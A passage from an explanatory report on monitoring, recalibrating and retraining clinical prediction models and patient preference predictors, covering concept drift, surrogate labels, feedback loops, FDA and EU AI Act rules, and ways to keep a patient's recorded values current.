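Importance weighting assumes that P(Y | X) hasn't changed, which is false under concept drift. For example, two hospitals might have identical patients this month and use the same model, but only one has a new drug that halves deaths. The model's inputs and predictions are the same at both hospitals, so any method that uses only those must give both the same accuracy estimate. If the model's actual accuracy differs between them, at least one estimate is wrong.

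Methods that allow for some concept drift need other assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method for cases where the outcome rate and a few inputs change together. It could help if a disease became rarer, because fewer patients would show signs of it, but not if a drug began saving patients whose records look the same as those of patients who used to die.

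Monitoring can also miss a change of mind. Stephan's posts have not changed in five years, so a monitor that compared his P4's inputs from month to month would detect no drift.

### When the patient can't answer

Monitoring a preference predictor requires patients' actual preferences, but doctors would use the predictor only when a patient can't answer. Some of these patients then die and others never regain the capacity to decide, so their predictions can't be checked against later answers. Monitoring that relies on new answers also loses many patients who can still speak for themselves. According to NEJM Clinician, a third of the 189 older people with advanced illness in the interview study had died by one year.

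The prediction can also affect whose answers are missing. Suppose a model predicts that 50 of 100 incapacitated patients would accept intensive treatment and that the other 50 would refuse it. It is right about 35 in each group, and doctors follow its predictions. Thirty of the 50 patients who receive treatment recover enough to say what they would have wanted, compared with only five of the 50 who don't receive it.

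Now suppose attitudes change, so that 30 of the 50 predicted refusers would have accepted treatment. The model's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. But if the survivors are typical of their groups, its predictions are correct for 21 of the 30 treated survivors and two of the five untreated ones, or 66%. Accuracy measured among survivors therefore falls by only about four points instead of 15, because most of the patients with wrong predictions have died. Mistaken predictions of acceptance are much easier to discover, because treated patients are more likely to survive and report the mistake.

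Survivors' answers can also mislead because the illness may have changed what they want. A man who is glad that doctors amputated his leg may not have wanted the operation when he was last able to decide for himself.

### Substitutes for the patient's answer

Dolin and colleagues discuss surrogate labels, which are recorded facts that stand in for an outcome nobody has observed, such as a billing code in place of a confirmed diagnosis. They warn that these labels can be noisy and become less reliable over time. For patient preferences, the main candidates for surrogate labels are changed resuscitation orders, revised directives and repeat interviews.

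Resuscitation orders are the easiest to collect, because hospitals already record and date them. But a doctor may write a do-not-resuscitate order because the patient's chances have worsened, or because a relative asked for it after the patient lost capacity. If that relative had seen the model's prediction, the order could repeat it, making the model appear right. An unchanged order is also weak evidence, because nobody may have asked again. In the study described earlier, the recorded code status disagreed with the patient's stated preference almost a quarter of the time.

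A revised directive is closer to the patient's own words, but only some people have a directive, and they may be unusually settled in their views. A count of revisions also misses people who change their minds without rewriting the document, and it includes people who only name a new surrogate.

Repeat interviews come closest to what a monitor needs, provided that patients answer. *The Impact of Advance Directive Perspectives on the Completion of Life-Sustaining Treatment* followed 64 people with heart failure for three months. Only 34 answered the questions about life-sustaining treatment at the start, and 28 at the end. Among those who answered, the share who wanted resuscitation fell from 38% (13 people) to 18% (five people), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some patients may have changed their minds, or those who wanted resuscitation may have been less willing to answer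 the second time.

The results also depend on how often interviewers ask and what they ask about. Murali and colleagues found more change in studies with more rounds of questions, so a hospital that moves from yearly to quarterly interviews could appear to find new drift. Robinson and colleagues note that older people's choices about specific treatments don't always reflect their underlying values. A woman's answer about ventilators may therefore be a good check on a model that predicts that choice but a poor one on a model meant to describe what matters to her.

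The care patients received can be a poor guide to the care they wanted. In *Dynamic preferences for site of death*, a study of people with advanced chronic organ failure, 51.5% said in their last interview before death that they would prefer to die at home, but 57.6% died in hospital. Agreement between individual patients' preferred and actual places of death was barely above chance (kappa 0.07). A model trained or tested on place of death would mostly reflect what care was available.

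These substitutes may also be biased. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* says that people are far more likely to move from aggressive treatment towards comfort care than the reverse. If so, old records used as labels would overstate how many patients want aggressive treatment. But among the American cancer patients who chose between longer life and pain relief, almost equal numbers switched each way in the first month. A hospital should therefore check its own patients before applying a standard correction.

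### When changes cancel out

A hospital that looks only at the total can miss changes in patients' preferences, even when their answers are complete and honest. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients said they would accept a treatment and the other 500 said they would refuse it. Since then, 160 patients in each group have changed their minds, so the number who would accept is still 500.

| Old preference | Would accept now | Would refuse now | Total |
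|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 340 | 160 | 500 |
| Refuse | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is still 50%, but a model that repeats the old preferences now misrepresents 320 people. Etkind and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a small scale among frail patients. The share who rated extending life as important stayed between 32% and 43%, but about two in five patients changed their rating by more than a point.

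Several of the monitors would miss the 320. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability of accepting to everyone who once said yes, and 5% to everyone who once said no. Its average prediction and the actual acceptance rate are both 50%, so the ratio of observed to expected acceptances is exactly 1 and the calibration intercept is 0. A CUSUM chart for higher or lower odds would have no sustained change to detect. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of yes-or-no answers from the same people, would also find nothing, because it tests whether more people switched one way than the other, and here equal numbers switched each way.

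The calibration slope, by contrast, would fall from 1 to about 0.26. Of the patients with a 95% prediction, only 68% would now accept, and of those with a 5% prediction, 32% would, so the slope is log(0.68 / 0.32) / log(0.95 / 0.05). Discrimination would also fall, to an area under the curve of 0.68. A CUSUM chart with γ below 1, designed to detect predictions that are too extreme, would probably raise an alarm quickly.

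The most direct check is to compare each person's old and new answers. Persistence here is 68%, so 32% of people appear to have switched. Kappa, which corrects for the 50% agreement expected by chance, is 0.36. Some of the apparent switches would be misreports, so the hospital would also need to retest people within a few days. If 18% contradict themselves in that retest, the formula from the section on noise gives a real rate of change of (0.32 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 22%. Asking roughly 330 people twice would be enough to estimate the 32% figure to within five percentage points.

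These measures help less with a PPP that gives everyone the same 50% prediction, because its overall calibration stays perfect. But the switches might follow a pattern. Suppose 400 of the patients have developed worse pain, half of them used to accept, and all 160 people who switched from accepting to refusing are in this group. Their acceptance rate has fallen to 10%, while the rate among the other 600 has risen to 77%. The PPP's 50% prediction is now badly wrong for both groups. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether a model's errors have moved from one kind of patient to another. This test would reveal the change even if the overall error rate had stayed the same, provided someone had recorded the patients' pain.

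Each P4 makes predictions about only one person, but a hospital with several hundred P4s could compare their predictions with new answers from the patients and pool the results. This would show how often P4s in general are out of date, but not whether Stephan's is.

With few interviewers available, the hospital would also have to decide whom to ask. Dolin and colleagues suggest focusing effort where a model is least certain, because it often performs worst there. For outdated preferences, this could send interviewers to the wrong people. Stephan's old posts agree with each other, so his P4 might be very confident, which would put him near the bottom of the list. A random sample would at least give him the same chance of being interviewed as everyone else, and the hospital could add extra interviews for patients whose latest evidence is several years old.

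## Recalibrating and retraining a deployed model

When monitoring shows that a model overestimates deaths, the hospital can correct it in several ways, from adding one number to every prediction to building a new model. Bigger changes can fix more kinds of error, but they need more data, and with too few patients they can make a usable model worse.

### From one number to a new model

Let p be the model's original prediction, L its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and q the updated prediction.

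| Update | New log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)) | What recent patients' outcomes have to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | a + L | One number |
| Intercept and slope | a + bL | Two numbers |
| Flexible model recalibration | f(L) | A smooth curve |
| Refitting | a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … | A new weight for every input |
| Full retraining | No fixed form | The inputs, the type of model and all its parameters |

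An intercept update multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. Adding a slope, b, also narrows the spread of predictions if b is below 1, or widens it if b is above 1. A flexible curve can correct a model that is accurate for low-risk patients but predicts twice the true risk for high-risk ones.

These three updates use only the model's prediction, so they work on any model that produces a probability. They keep patients in the same order of risk if b is positive and the curve always rises, so they can repair calibration but not discrimination. To change the order, developers have to refit the weights or retrain the model. They have less guidance for complex models. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers and found no updating methods specific to deep neural networks.

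### An intercept update for EuroSCORE

By the end of the British and Irish heart surgery study, the original EuroSCORE predicted that 7.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 2.8% did. The shift needed to turn one average into the other is

a = log(0.028 / 0.972) − log(0.076 / 0.924) ≈ −1.05.

A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Subtracting 1.05 gives −3.25, which is a risk of about 4%. The woman with the failing heart valve, who would accept any risk below 5%, would now be told her risk is 2.8% instead of 7.6%, so she would have the operation.

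Matching averages this way is only approximate, because lowering everyone's log-odds by 1.05 doesn't lower the log-odds of the average risk by exactly 1.05. Suppose nine patients in ten have a predicted risk of 2% and the tenth has one of 58%. The average is again 7.6%, but the same shift lowers it only to 3.9%, and reaching 2.8% would take a shift of about −1.5. In practice, statisticians fit *a* to the individual patients, choosing the value that makes the predicted risks add up to the actual number of deaths.

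Even a well-fitted intercept update changes every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. If surgeons have become much better at valve operations but no better at bypasses, the update will leave predicted risk too low for bypass patients and too high for valve patients.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to decide how extensively to update a model. The developer first tests whether a refitted model fits the new patients significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, the developer keeps the original. If it does, the developer tests refitting against updating only the intercept, then against updating the intercept and slope, and chooses the first of these simpler updates that refitting doesn't significantly improve on.

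A test of this procedure used a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. The model was developed on 409 clinic patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer, and tested on 278 men from a screening study, 49% of whom did. The procedure selected an intercept update of +2.58, which would raise a predicted 10% chance of indolent cancer to 59%. A man deciding whether to have his prostate removed might well choose differently if told 59% instead of 10%.

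Refitting the same model would have been a mistake because, with so few men, the new weights partly reflected chance. One weight went from −0.05 to −1.74. After correction for this overfitting, the refitted model explained less of the variation in outcomes than the model with only a new intercept.

For a model predicting death after brain injury, the procedure led to refitting instead. The average prediction was almost exactly right, but age and unresponsive pupils were more strongly linked to death in the 822 new patients than in the original data.

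Vergouwe and colleagues designed their procedure for logistic regression. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that also works for machine-learning models. In simulations, it generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, an intercept correction when only the outcome rate had changed, and refitting when the links between inputs and outcome had changed. The test was more conservative on two models from VA hospitals. With few new patients, it sometimes recommended a simpler update than later results suggested would have been best.

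### Comparisons on real patients

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used data on US lung transplants from 2007–2009 to build a model that predicted death within a year of transplant. Of the patients in those data, 17.8% died within a year. The researchers then applied the model to 10,948 patients who had transplants in 2010–2015, of whom 13.2% died within a year. After each quarter they updated the model, then tested it on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

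| Quarterly update | Brier score | Area under the curve | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Vergouwe and colleagues' procedure | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Quarterly refitting was no better than leaving the model unchanged on the Brier score and worse on the other two measures, because it estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. Refitting each quarter on the latest two years of data instead improved the Brier score to 0.113, level with the simple updates.

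The study probably overstates the benefit of frequent updating. The researchers used each quarter's outcomes to update predictions for the next quarter, but one-year survival isn't known until the year is over. A real transplant programme would have to use patients from at least a year earlier. No update made the model good at distinguishing patients who would survive the year from those who would not, since an area under the curve of about 0.6 is not far above chance.

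Survival rates changed much faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 patients admitted to Northwell Health hospitals in New York. Of the patients whose data were used to build and first test the models, 77% survived 28 days, compared with 89% of later patients. The program checked predictions for the most recent 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new patients, and updated a model whenever its predictions were off by more than 3 percentage points on average.

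Without updates, the main model was off by 11.9 points. Updating the intercept reduced the error to 2.1 points, updating both the intercept and slope reduced it to 1.6, and refitting the model reduced it to 1.4. Levy and colleagues chose to update the intercept and slope because this needs fewer patients than refitting and keeps the same inputs.

The data also exclude patients with a do-not-resuscitate order unless staff placed it within five days of death. Updating the model on these data therefore can't show how well it fits people who refused resuscitation earlier.

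In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) varied the number of outcomes available for an update. Their score estimates whether a US high-school student has attempted suicide in the past year, using 14 answers about topics such as bullying, sleep and drinking. They built it on the 2015 national survey and applied it to four later ones. It ranked students almost equally well every time but overestimated the average risk in three of the four.

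Refitting the score on 250 students, only about 19 to 27 of whom reported an attempt, lowered the area under the curve by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score unchanged. Updating the intercept beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 students, updating the intercept brought calibration within the researchers' target in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. With 2,000 students, the intercept update met the target in at least 92% of repetitions.

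In 2021 the score was already well calibrated, and updating it mainly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* also found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, models that were never updated stayed closer to perfect calibration than updated ones. So a hospital shouldn't update a model merely because a year has passed. Newer data didn't reliably help either. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 2015 score with one built on the survey just before each test survey, only one of the three replacements met their calibration target.

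Frequent full retraining can work when outcomes are plentiful. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used data from 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model predicts at triage whether a child will need admission, and adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of the beds needed that day. They replayed five years of visits and retrained the model at intervals from a week to three years, or never.

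The average error was 2.57 beds a day with weekly retraining and 2.73 with monthly retraining, a difference that was not statistically significant. It rose to 4.08 with yearly retraining and 7.69 with none. By 2024, the model without retraining was wrong by more than 10 beds a day. The researchers did not test a monthly intercept update, which might have done nearly as well.

The number of recent outcomes seems to explain much of the difference between these studies. Refitting did harm when the data included about 20 suicide attempts, and it brought no overall gain with 60 transplant deaths. It matched the simpler updates in New York, where a window of 2,000 patients contained roughly 220 deaths on average. The Perth hospital admitted more than 1,100 children a month and knew each outcome soon after the prediction. A simple update is better suited to outcomes that are rare or slow to appear,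 such as death within a year. The models also differed in size and in how much conditions had changed around them, so a hospital couldn't adopt these figures as thresholds.

### The patient who has changed

All of these updates rely on group data. Suppose a PPP gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of refusing a treatment, and 70 of them would refuse. Attitudes then shift, and 15 of those 70 would now accept. The developer surveys the patients again, finds that only 55% would refuse, and shifts the model's intercept to match. Every patient's predicted chance of refusing drops to 55%.

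The model is calibrated again, but it still rates refusal as the more likely choice for all 100 patients, including the 15 who changed their minds. For the 55 who still refuse, the prediction has moved further from the truth. Their doctors will see almost even odds, although nothing about these patients has changed.

An intercept update does nothing if changes cancel out. In the previous section's example, 160 of 500 accepters and 160 of 500 refusers changed their preference, but the model still predicted a 95% chance of accepting for the first group and 5% for the second. A slope update would change those predictions to 68% and 32%. This update is worth making because a surrogate who hears 68% is more likely to keep asking questions than one who hears 95%. But the model would still rate the wrong choice as more likely for the same 320 people.

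Refitting can do better if the record contains information that correlates with the change in preference. In that example, everyone who switched to refusing had worse pain. A refitted model that used pain as an input would favor the wrong choice for 180 people instead of 320. Those 180 have records just like those of patients who want the opposite, so only a new answer from them would distinguish the two groups.

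Developers can't even give Stephan's P4 its own intercept update. If pooled results from many P4s showed that predictions based on five-year-old text are much too confident, developers could lower the confidence of his prediction too. That would be an improvement, but the adjustment would reflect what usually happens to people with old data, not what happened to him.

Similarly, updating a risk model can correct the valve patient's estimated risk of death to 2.8%, but it can't show whether she would still accept that risk.

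### Retraining on the old model's decisions

Doctors' responses to a model affect the recent outcomes used to correct its errors. When the model is retrained, outcomes that its assumptions helped produce can therefore be treated as evidence for those assumptions.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Using records from 2015–2020, the model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so he and others like him over the next five years go without it and die. When developers retrain the model on data from those years, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough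 to save some of them, but the new data can't show that because none of them received it.

Monitoring a deployed model's performance may not reveal harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that cause such harm with no loss of performance after deployment. It also finds that a fall in discrimination can be a sign that a model is helping.

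Recalibration can also cause harm when doctors have used a model's predictions to prevent deaths. In the earlier example, 100 patients had a 40% risk of death, but doctors watched them more closely and only 25 died. If the hospital recalibrates the model to 25%, doctors may watch such patients less closely, and deaths could return to 40. Davis and colleagues, who tracked the models at Vanderbilt, warn that such updates can remove useful signals. Scotland faces this problem with SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, GPs can already see the third version's scores and may act on them. A fourth version trained on the admissions that followed could therefore underestimate the risk for patients whom GPs had helped to keep out of hospital.

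*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a simulation in which a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining. Another model predicting death lost 8% to 15% because its developers trained it after the hospital had begun using a kidney injury model. Using one model can therefore make the data less reliable for training another, even if nobody retrains the first.

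The same could happen to a model of preferences. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients of a certain kind would refuse a treatment, and a PPP correctly gives each a 70% chance of refusing. When these patients lose capacity, their surrogates would all decide correctly without the prediction, but some follow it instead. If 70% of the surrogates of the 30 patients who would accept follow the prediction and refuse, staff will record 91 refusals. After developers retrain the model on those records, its prediction rises to 91%. If 91% of such surrogates then follow it, staff will record 97 refusals, even though no patient has changed their mind. If attitudes later shifted towards treatment, the change would hardly appear in these records.

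Developers of a preference model could avoid this by training it only on what patients themselves said, and by marking every decision made after someone had seen a prediction. For risk models, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each treatment, such as survival with ECMO and survival without it, which is also what a patient choosing between the two needs to know. But these predictions require randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. If hardly anyone like the transplant patient receives ECMO, there will be little data to learn from. Another option is to randomise hospitals or wards to use the model or not. This shows whether the model helps, though the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

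### Who may change a model and who must watch it

Hospitals have often relied on staff to notice when a model goes wrong. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, argue that hospitals should rely on staff complaints only as a last resort. They want data scientists to monitor performance and update models, while clinicians and IT staff watch for events such as a new guideline or a change in how the hospital codes diagnoses. But a hospital that buys a model may have no right to alter it, and the company that sells it may need a regulator's permission to do so.

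In the United States, a company that significantly changes an approved AI medical device may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to avoid this by agreeing a predetermined change control plan with the FDA. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A yearly intercept update could fit into such a plan, and so could retraining if the company can say beforehand how it will check the result.

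A plan lets a company make changes but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when one is needed. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request imposed no new duties. Device makers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but those reports are unlikely to reveal a risk estimate that is five points too high.

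The European Union's AI Act requires more on paper. The supplier of a high-risk system has to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and the organisation using it has to monitor how it works. If a system keeps learning after release, the supplier can make changes without a new assessment if it specified them in the first one. The supplier also has to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, the feedback problem described above.

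Those duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in eight listed categories, which include some tools for emergency triage, and from August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. The original Act placed medical devices in this second group. The duties for the eight categories are unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, says that the EU has only gained more time. Meanwhile, European medical device law still requires manufacturers to follow up on their products after sale, though its rules are not specific to AI.

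None of these American or European rules specifically requires checking whether patients' values have changed. Davis, Embí and Matheny list patients' preferences and care goals among the things that can shift and make a model less accurate, but their framework is only advice. It's also unclear whether the rules would cover a P4, because it predicts what a person would choose rather than whether they have a disease or how it will progress. Even if they did, a company could retrain Stephan's P4 on schedule and pass every test in its plan even if nobody had asked him, while he could still answer, whether he stood by his old posts.

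## Keeping one patient's recorded values current

Until a few days before he reached Marta's hospital, Stephan could have said whether he stood by his posts. A nurse treating his foot ulcer could have asked what he thought about amputation, and that short conversation would have helped Marta more than any adjustment to his P4.

### When to ask again

Advance care planning is supposed to be a continuing conversation, but *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes how it tends to become a single event that produces a form. Clinicians often can't open forms that a patient completed elsewhere, and many patients don't know they can change a form they've already completed.

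One remedy is to ask patients again at fixed intervals, but the right interval depends on how quickly they change their minds. Suppose patients report a yes-or-no preference correctly 90% of the time. If 2% of them switch each month, a recorded answer stays at least 80% likely to be right for about seven months. If 12% switch, it drops below 80% after little more than a month. Both rates are consistent with the study of American cancer patients described earlier. Just before a yearly review, the answer would be 75% likely to be right at the lower rate and 51% at the higher one.

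A hospital can also ask about a patient's values after particular events. Funer and Hempeler describe record systems that prompt staff to start a conversation when a patient reaches a certain age or receives a certain diagnosis, and others that notify staff when a model predicts a high risk of death. They report early evidence that such prompts lead to more advance care planning. The same prompts could remind staff to revisit an earlier conversation. For Stephan, good times to ask again would have been after his first foot ulcer, a loss of sight or any hospital stay.

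Nothing in the medical records would have prompted staff to ask about the patient's values again after Anya was born, so staff also need to ask now and then whether anything important has changed in a patient's life. Reviews prompted by events can't replace regularly scheduled ones, because many older people with advanced illness wavered in their preferences even while their health was stable.

Hospital admission is a convenient but awkward time to ask patients about their values. Some are already too confused to answer, as Stephan was, and others may give answers that reflect a bad week. Staff need to know what a patient wants during this stay, but they should ask again some months later before recording any change as lasting.

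Each extra round of questions takes time and energy from people who are ill. Staff could reduce the burden by reading back the last answer and asking whether it still holds. That takes a minute, but patients can easily say yes without thinking. A reasonable compromise is to use the quick check most of the time and ask the full question afresh after a serious event.

Asking patients about their values can also change what they say. Earp and colleagues point out that people planning their care may present a polished version of themselves, stressing family or religion and playing down their wish for personal freedom. A woman whose daughter sits beside her at every review may give consistent answers that differ from what she would say alone. A patient who hears the same question for the third time may suspect that staff didn't like the first two answers.

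It's also uncertain how much a more current record would improve care, and updating a directive doesn't help if doctors can't find it. Earp and colleagues cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the evidence is mixed, but they point to low uptake, shallow reflection and poor timing, problems that better tools might reduce.

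### Predictions the patient can correct

Some proposals would use a P4 while the patient can still disagree with it. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or edit, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose a "P4-assisted living will", a living will being a directive about treatment. A person would formally consent to using a P4 while still able to decide, and then confirm that the living will fits their values as those values change.

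A patient's confirmation changes the moral standing of a prediction. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that a directive is an act as well as evidence. Signing a directive is a decision, whereas a P4's output only suggests what the patient would decide. If she reads the output and adopts it, she has made the kind of decision that Dworkin thought others must respect. She can also reject it, as Stephan could have done if he had received a draft saying he would refuse amputation.

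Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya say such a document could give clinicians "real-time" guidance, but it would be only as current as the last time the patient checked it.

If the P4 has learned mostly from old text, Stephan might read a draft based on his posts, recognise his own way of talking and sign it without much thought. The signed draft would then put this year's date on fears from seventeen years ago, and Marta would have less reason to question them than she has now.

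*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* suggests that people do defer to such systems. In its experiment, 15 people aged 40 and over trained a prototype called ACPAgent to act as their proxy. They first listed the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose whether they would want resuscitation in each. After choosing, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed.

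Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of their stated preferences during the workshop. The activities they valued hardly changed, but their goals and trade-offs did. One woman lowered both her ratings from 5 to 1 after a scenario about long dependency and the cost of a nursing home. A single workshop can't show much about how values change over years, but these revisions suggest that people can't fully state their trade-offs until they have a particular situation in mind.

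Participants said they agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but only 56 (75%) matched the choice they had just made. In the other 19 cases, the agent contradicted participants about their own wishes, and they accepted its recommendation in nine of them, almost half.

The 75% is also only slightly better than a simple guess would achieve. Someone who guessed the more popular answer among participants for each scenario would have been right 53 times out of 75, three fewer than the agent.

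Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, also warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating 86.7% as "a success metric", because people may have gone along with an agreeable system. One participant said the agent had given her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo responded that "if a system supplies the words, it also shapes them".

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project in Singapore, reports the same 86.7% from an early prototype. P4 is a "co-pilot" for people making difficult medical decisions. Its developers want it to learn how a person's priorities shift between situations, and to point out inconsistencies instead of treating preferences as fixed. This is a better aim than reproducing old answers, but a test would have to show that people still held their revised views a few weeks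 later when answering without the system's help.

### Choosing what to ask

A tired patient may answer only five or six questions, so it matters which ones staff choose. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical apps that could use the same model to choose the questions.

The first app, CareDecider, gives doctors a verdict on what a patient wants. A woman is in a coma after a car crash. She had told the app that she was strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. Partly for that reason, CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she wants artificial feeding.

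The other app, PrefList, gives doctors only the patient's own answers. Suppose a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission opens an account. The model infers that the cancer could return, so the app asks whether his preferences would change if he had a year to live. He says they wouldn't, and it then asks about a month to live. If the model is wrong, he has wasted a minute answering useless questions, whereas an error by CareDecider could lead to the wrong treatment. But McElfresh and colleagues warn that bias would be harder to notice in PrefList. For example, a model trained mostly on data from older white men might choose poor questions for everyone else.

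Statisticians call this kind of selection active learning. One common rule is to choose the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(D) − Σ P(v) H(D | v)

Here D is the decision, v is a possible answer to the question, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H is 1 when a yes-or-no decision could equally go either way and 0 when it is certain. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of accepting amputation, and a nurse asks whether he could live well with a prosthetic leg. He is equally likely to say yes or no. A yes would raise his chance of accepting to 80%, and a no would lower it to 20%. Either answer leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, down from 1, so the question is worth 0.28 bits. Asking whether he dislikes hospitals would be worth less than 0.01 bits if the answer moved the chance only to 55% or 45%.

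*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Parkinson's disease, where a drug may ease tremor but cause hallucinations. Each question is a choice between two sets of outcomes. The method selects the question that most reduces uncertainty about which treatment is better for the patients concerned, whereas standard methods select the one that reveals most about preferences in general. On partly simulated data covering 13 outcomes, it led to better treatment choices than existing methods after the same number of questions.

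Giordani and colleagues designed the method to learn an average clinician's views by questioning clinicians, so it would need adapting for individual patients. It would also have to allow for values that change. If a model treats it as certain that Stephan still dreads immobility, the calculated value of asking him again will be zero. The method will repeat a question only if the model's confidence in the old answer falls over time.

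Asking good questions also doesn't help if the model doesn't learn from the answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that giving language models 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the other choices correctly in one version of the test and 76% in another. Twenty answers can therefore be enough to predict a person's choices, at least in a task this simple, but developers can't assume that a language model will use them.

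### Showing dated evidence instead of a verdict

Once a patient can no longer answer, staff have to rely on whatever information already exists. Marchegiani argues that a P4 is the wrong tool for this. If the patient left relevant statements, the family should read them directly, because a generated answer hides who she was talking to and whether she was joking. If she didn't, the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other people. It is then effectively a PPP, but more misleading, because the family believes the answer comes from her own words.

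A defender of the P4 could reply that most people's evidence lies in between. A model might make a good prediction by combining a thousand messages that each reveal almost nothing about ventilators. Marchegiani would answer that such a prediction relies on what people with similar messages tend to want, not on values the patient expressed. This objection is strong for people who think a prediction must rest on the patient's own reasons, but not for those who mainly want it to be accurate.

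Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. Staff would type in a question, and the program would search the patient's messages and posts for passages with a related meaning. It would quote the passages word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment, each with its date, source and a link to the original.

In her example, a woman called Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. The program finds a July 2021 email to her sister saying she wouldn't want to live hooked up to machines. It also finds a November 2020 message to her partner, sent during an illness scare, saying she didn't want to leave her children alone.

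In another version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this to her family. Recently she had begun to doubt it but told only a close friend, because she feared her family's judgment. A P4 would probably follow the many older statements. Weighting recent text more heavily wouldn't necessarily help, because she was still repeating the church's view to her family while confiding in her friend. A retriever could show what she said to whom, which might help her family understand why her statements differ.

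Retrieval involves some interpretation too. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse treatment, and "my faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that she might want it, though neither is about life support. The advantage over a P4 is that her family can see both pieces of evidence and decide to ignore them.

For Stephan, a retriever would find the angry posts about immobility and show Marta how old they are. It couldn't find what he told Emily, and a list of quotations wouldn't show that he had stopped posting. Designers could add a timeline of how much he wrote each year, with the date of his last post. If Marta saw that he had posted nothing for five years, she would have good reason to ask who he had been talking to since, and so to phone Emily.

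A patient's old statements can also have too much influence when people read them in the patient's own words. Marchegiani worries that a P4 that imitates a patient's voice would distress the family and seem more reliable than it is. Stephan's real statement that he would rather be dead could have a similar effect, even with the date printed beneath it.

Privacy is a bigger problem for a retriever than for a P4. A search for someone's views on dying could reveal an affair or a friend's secret. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results before the family does. A patient with sepsis may not have time for this review.

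### How much an old statement is worth

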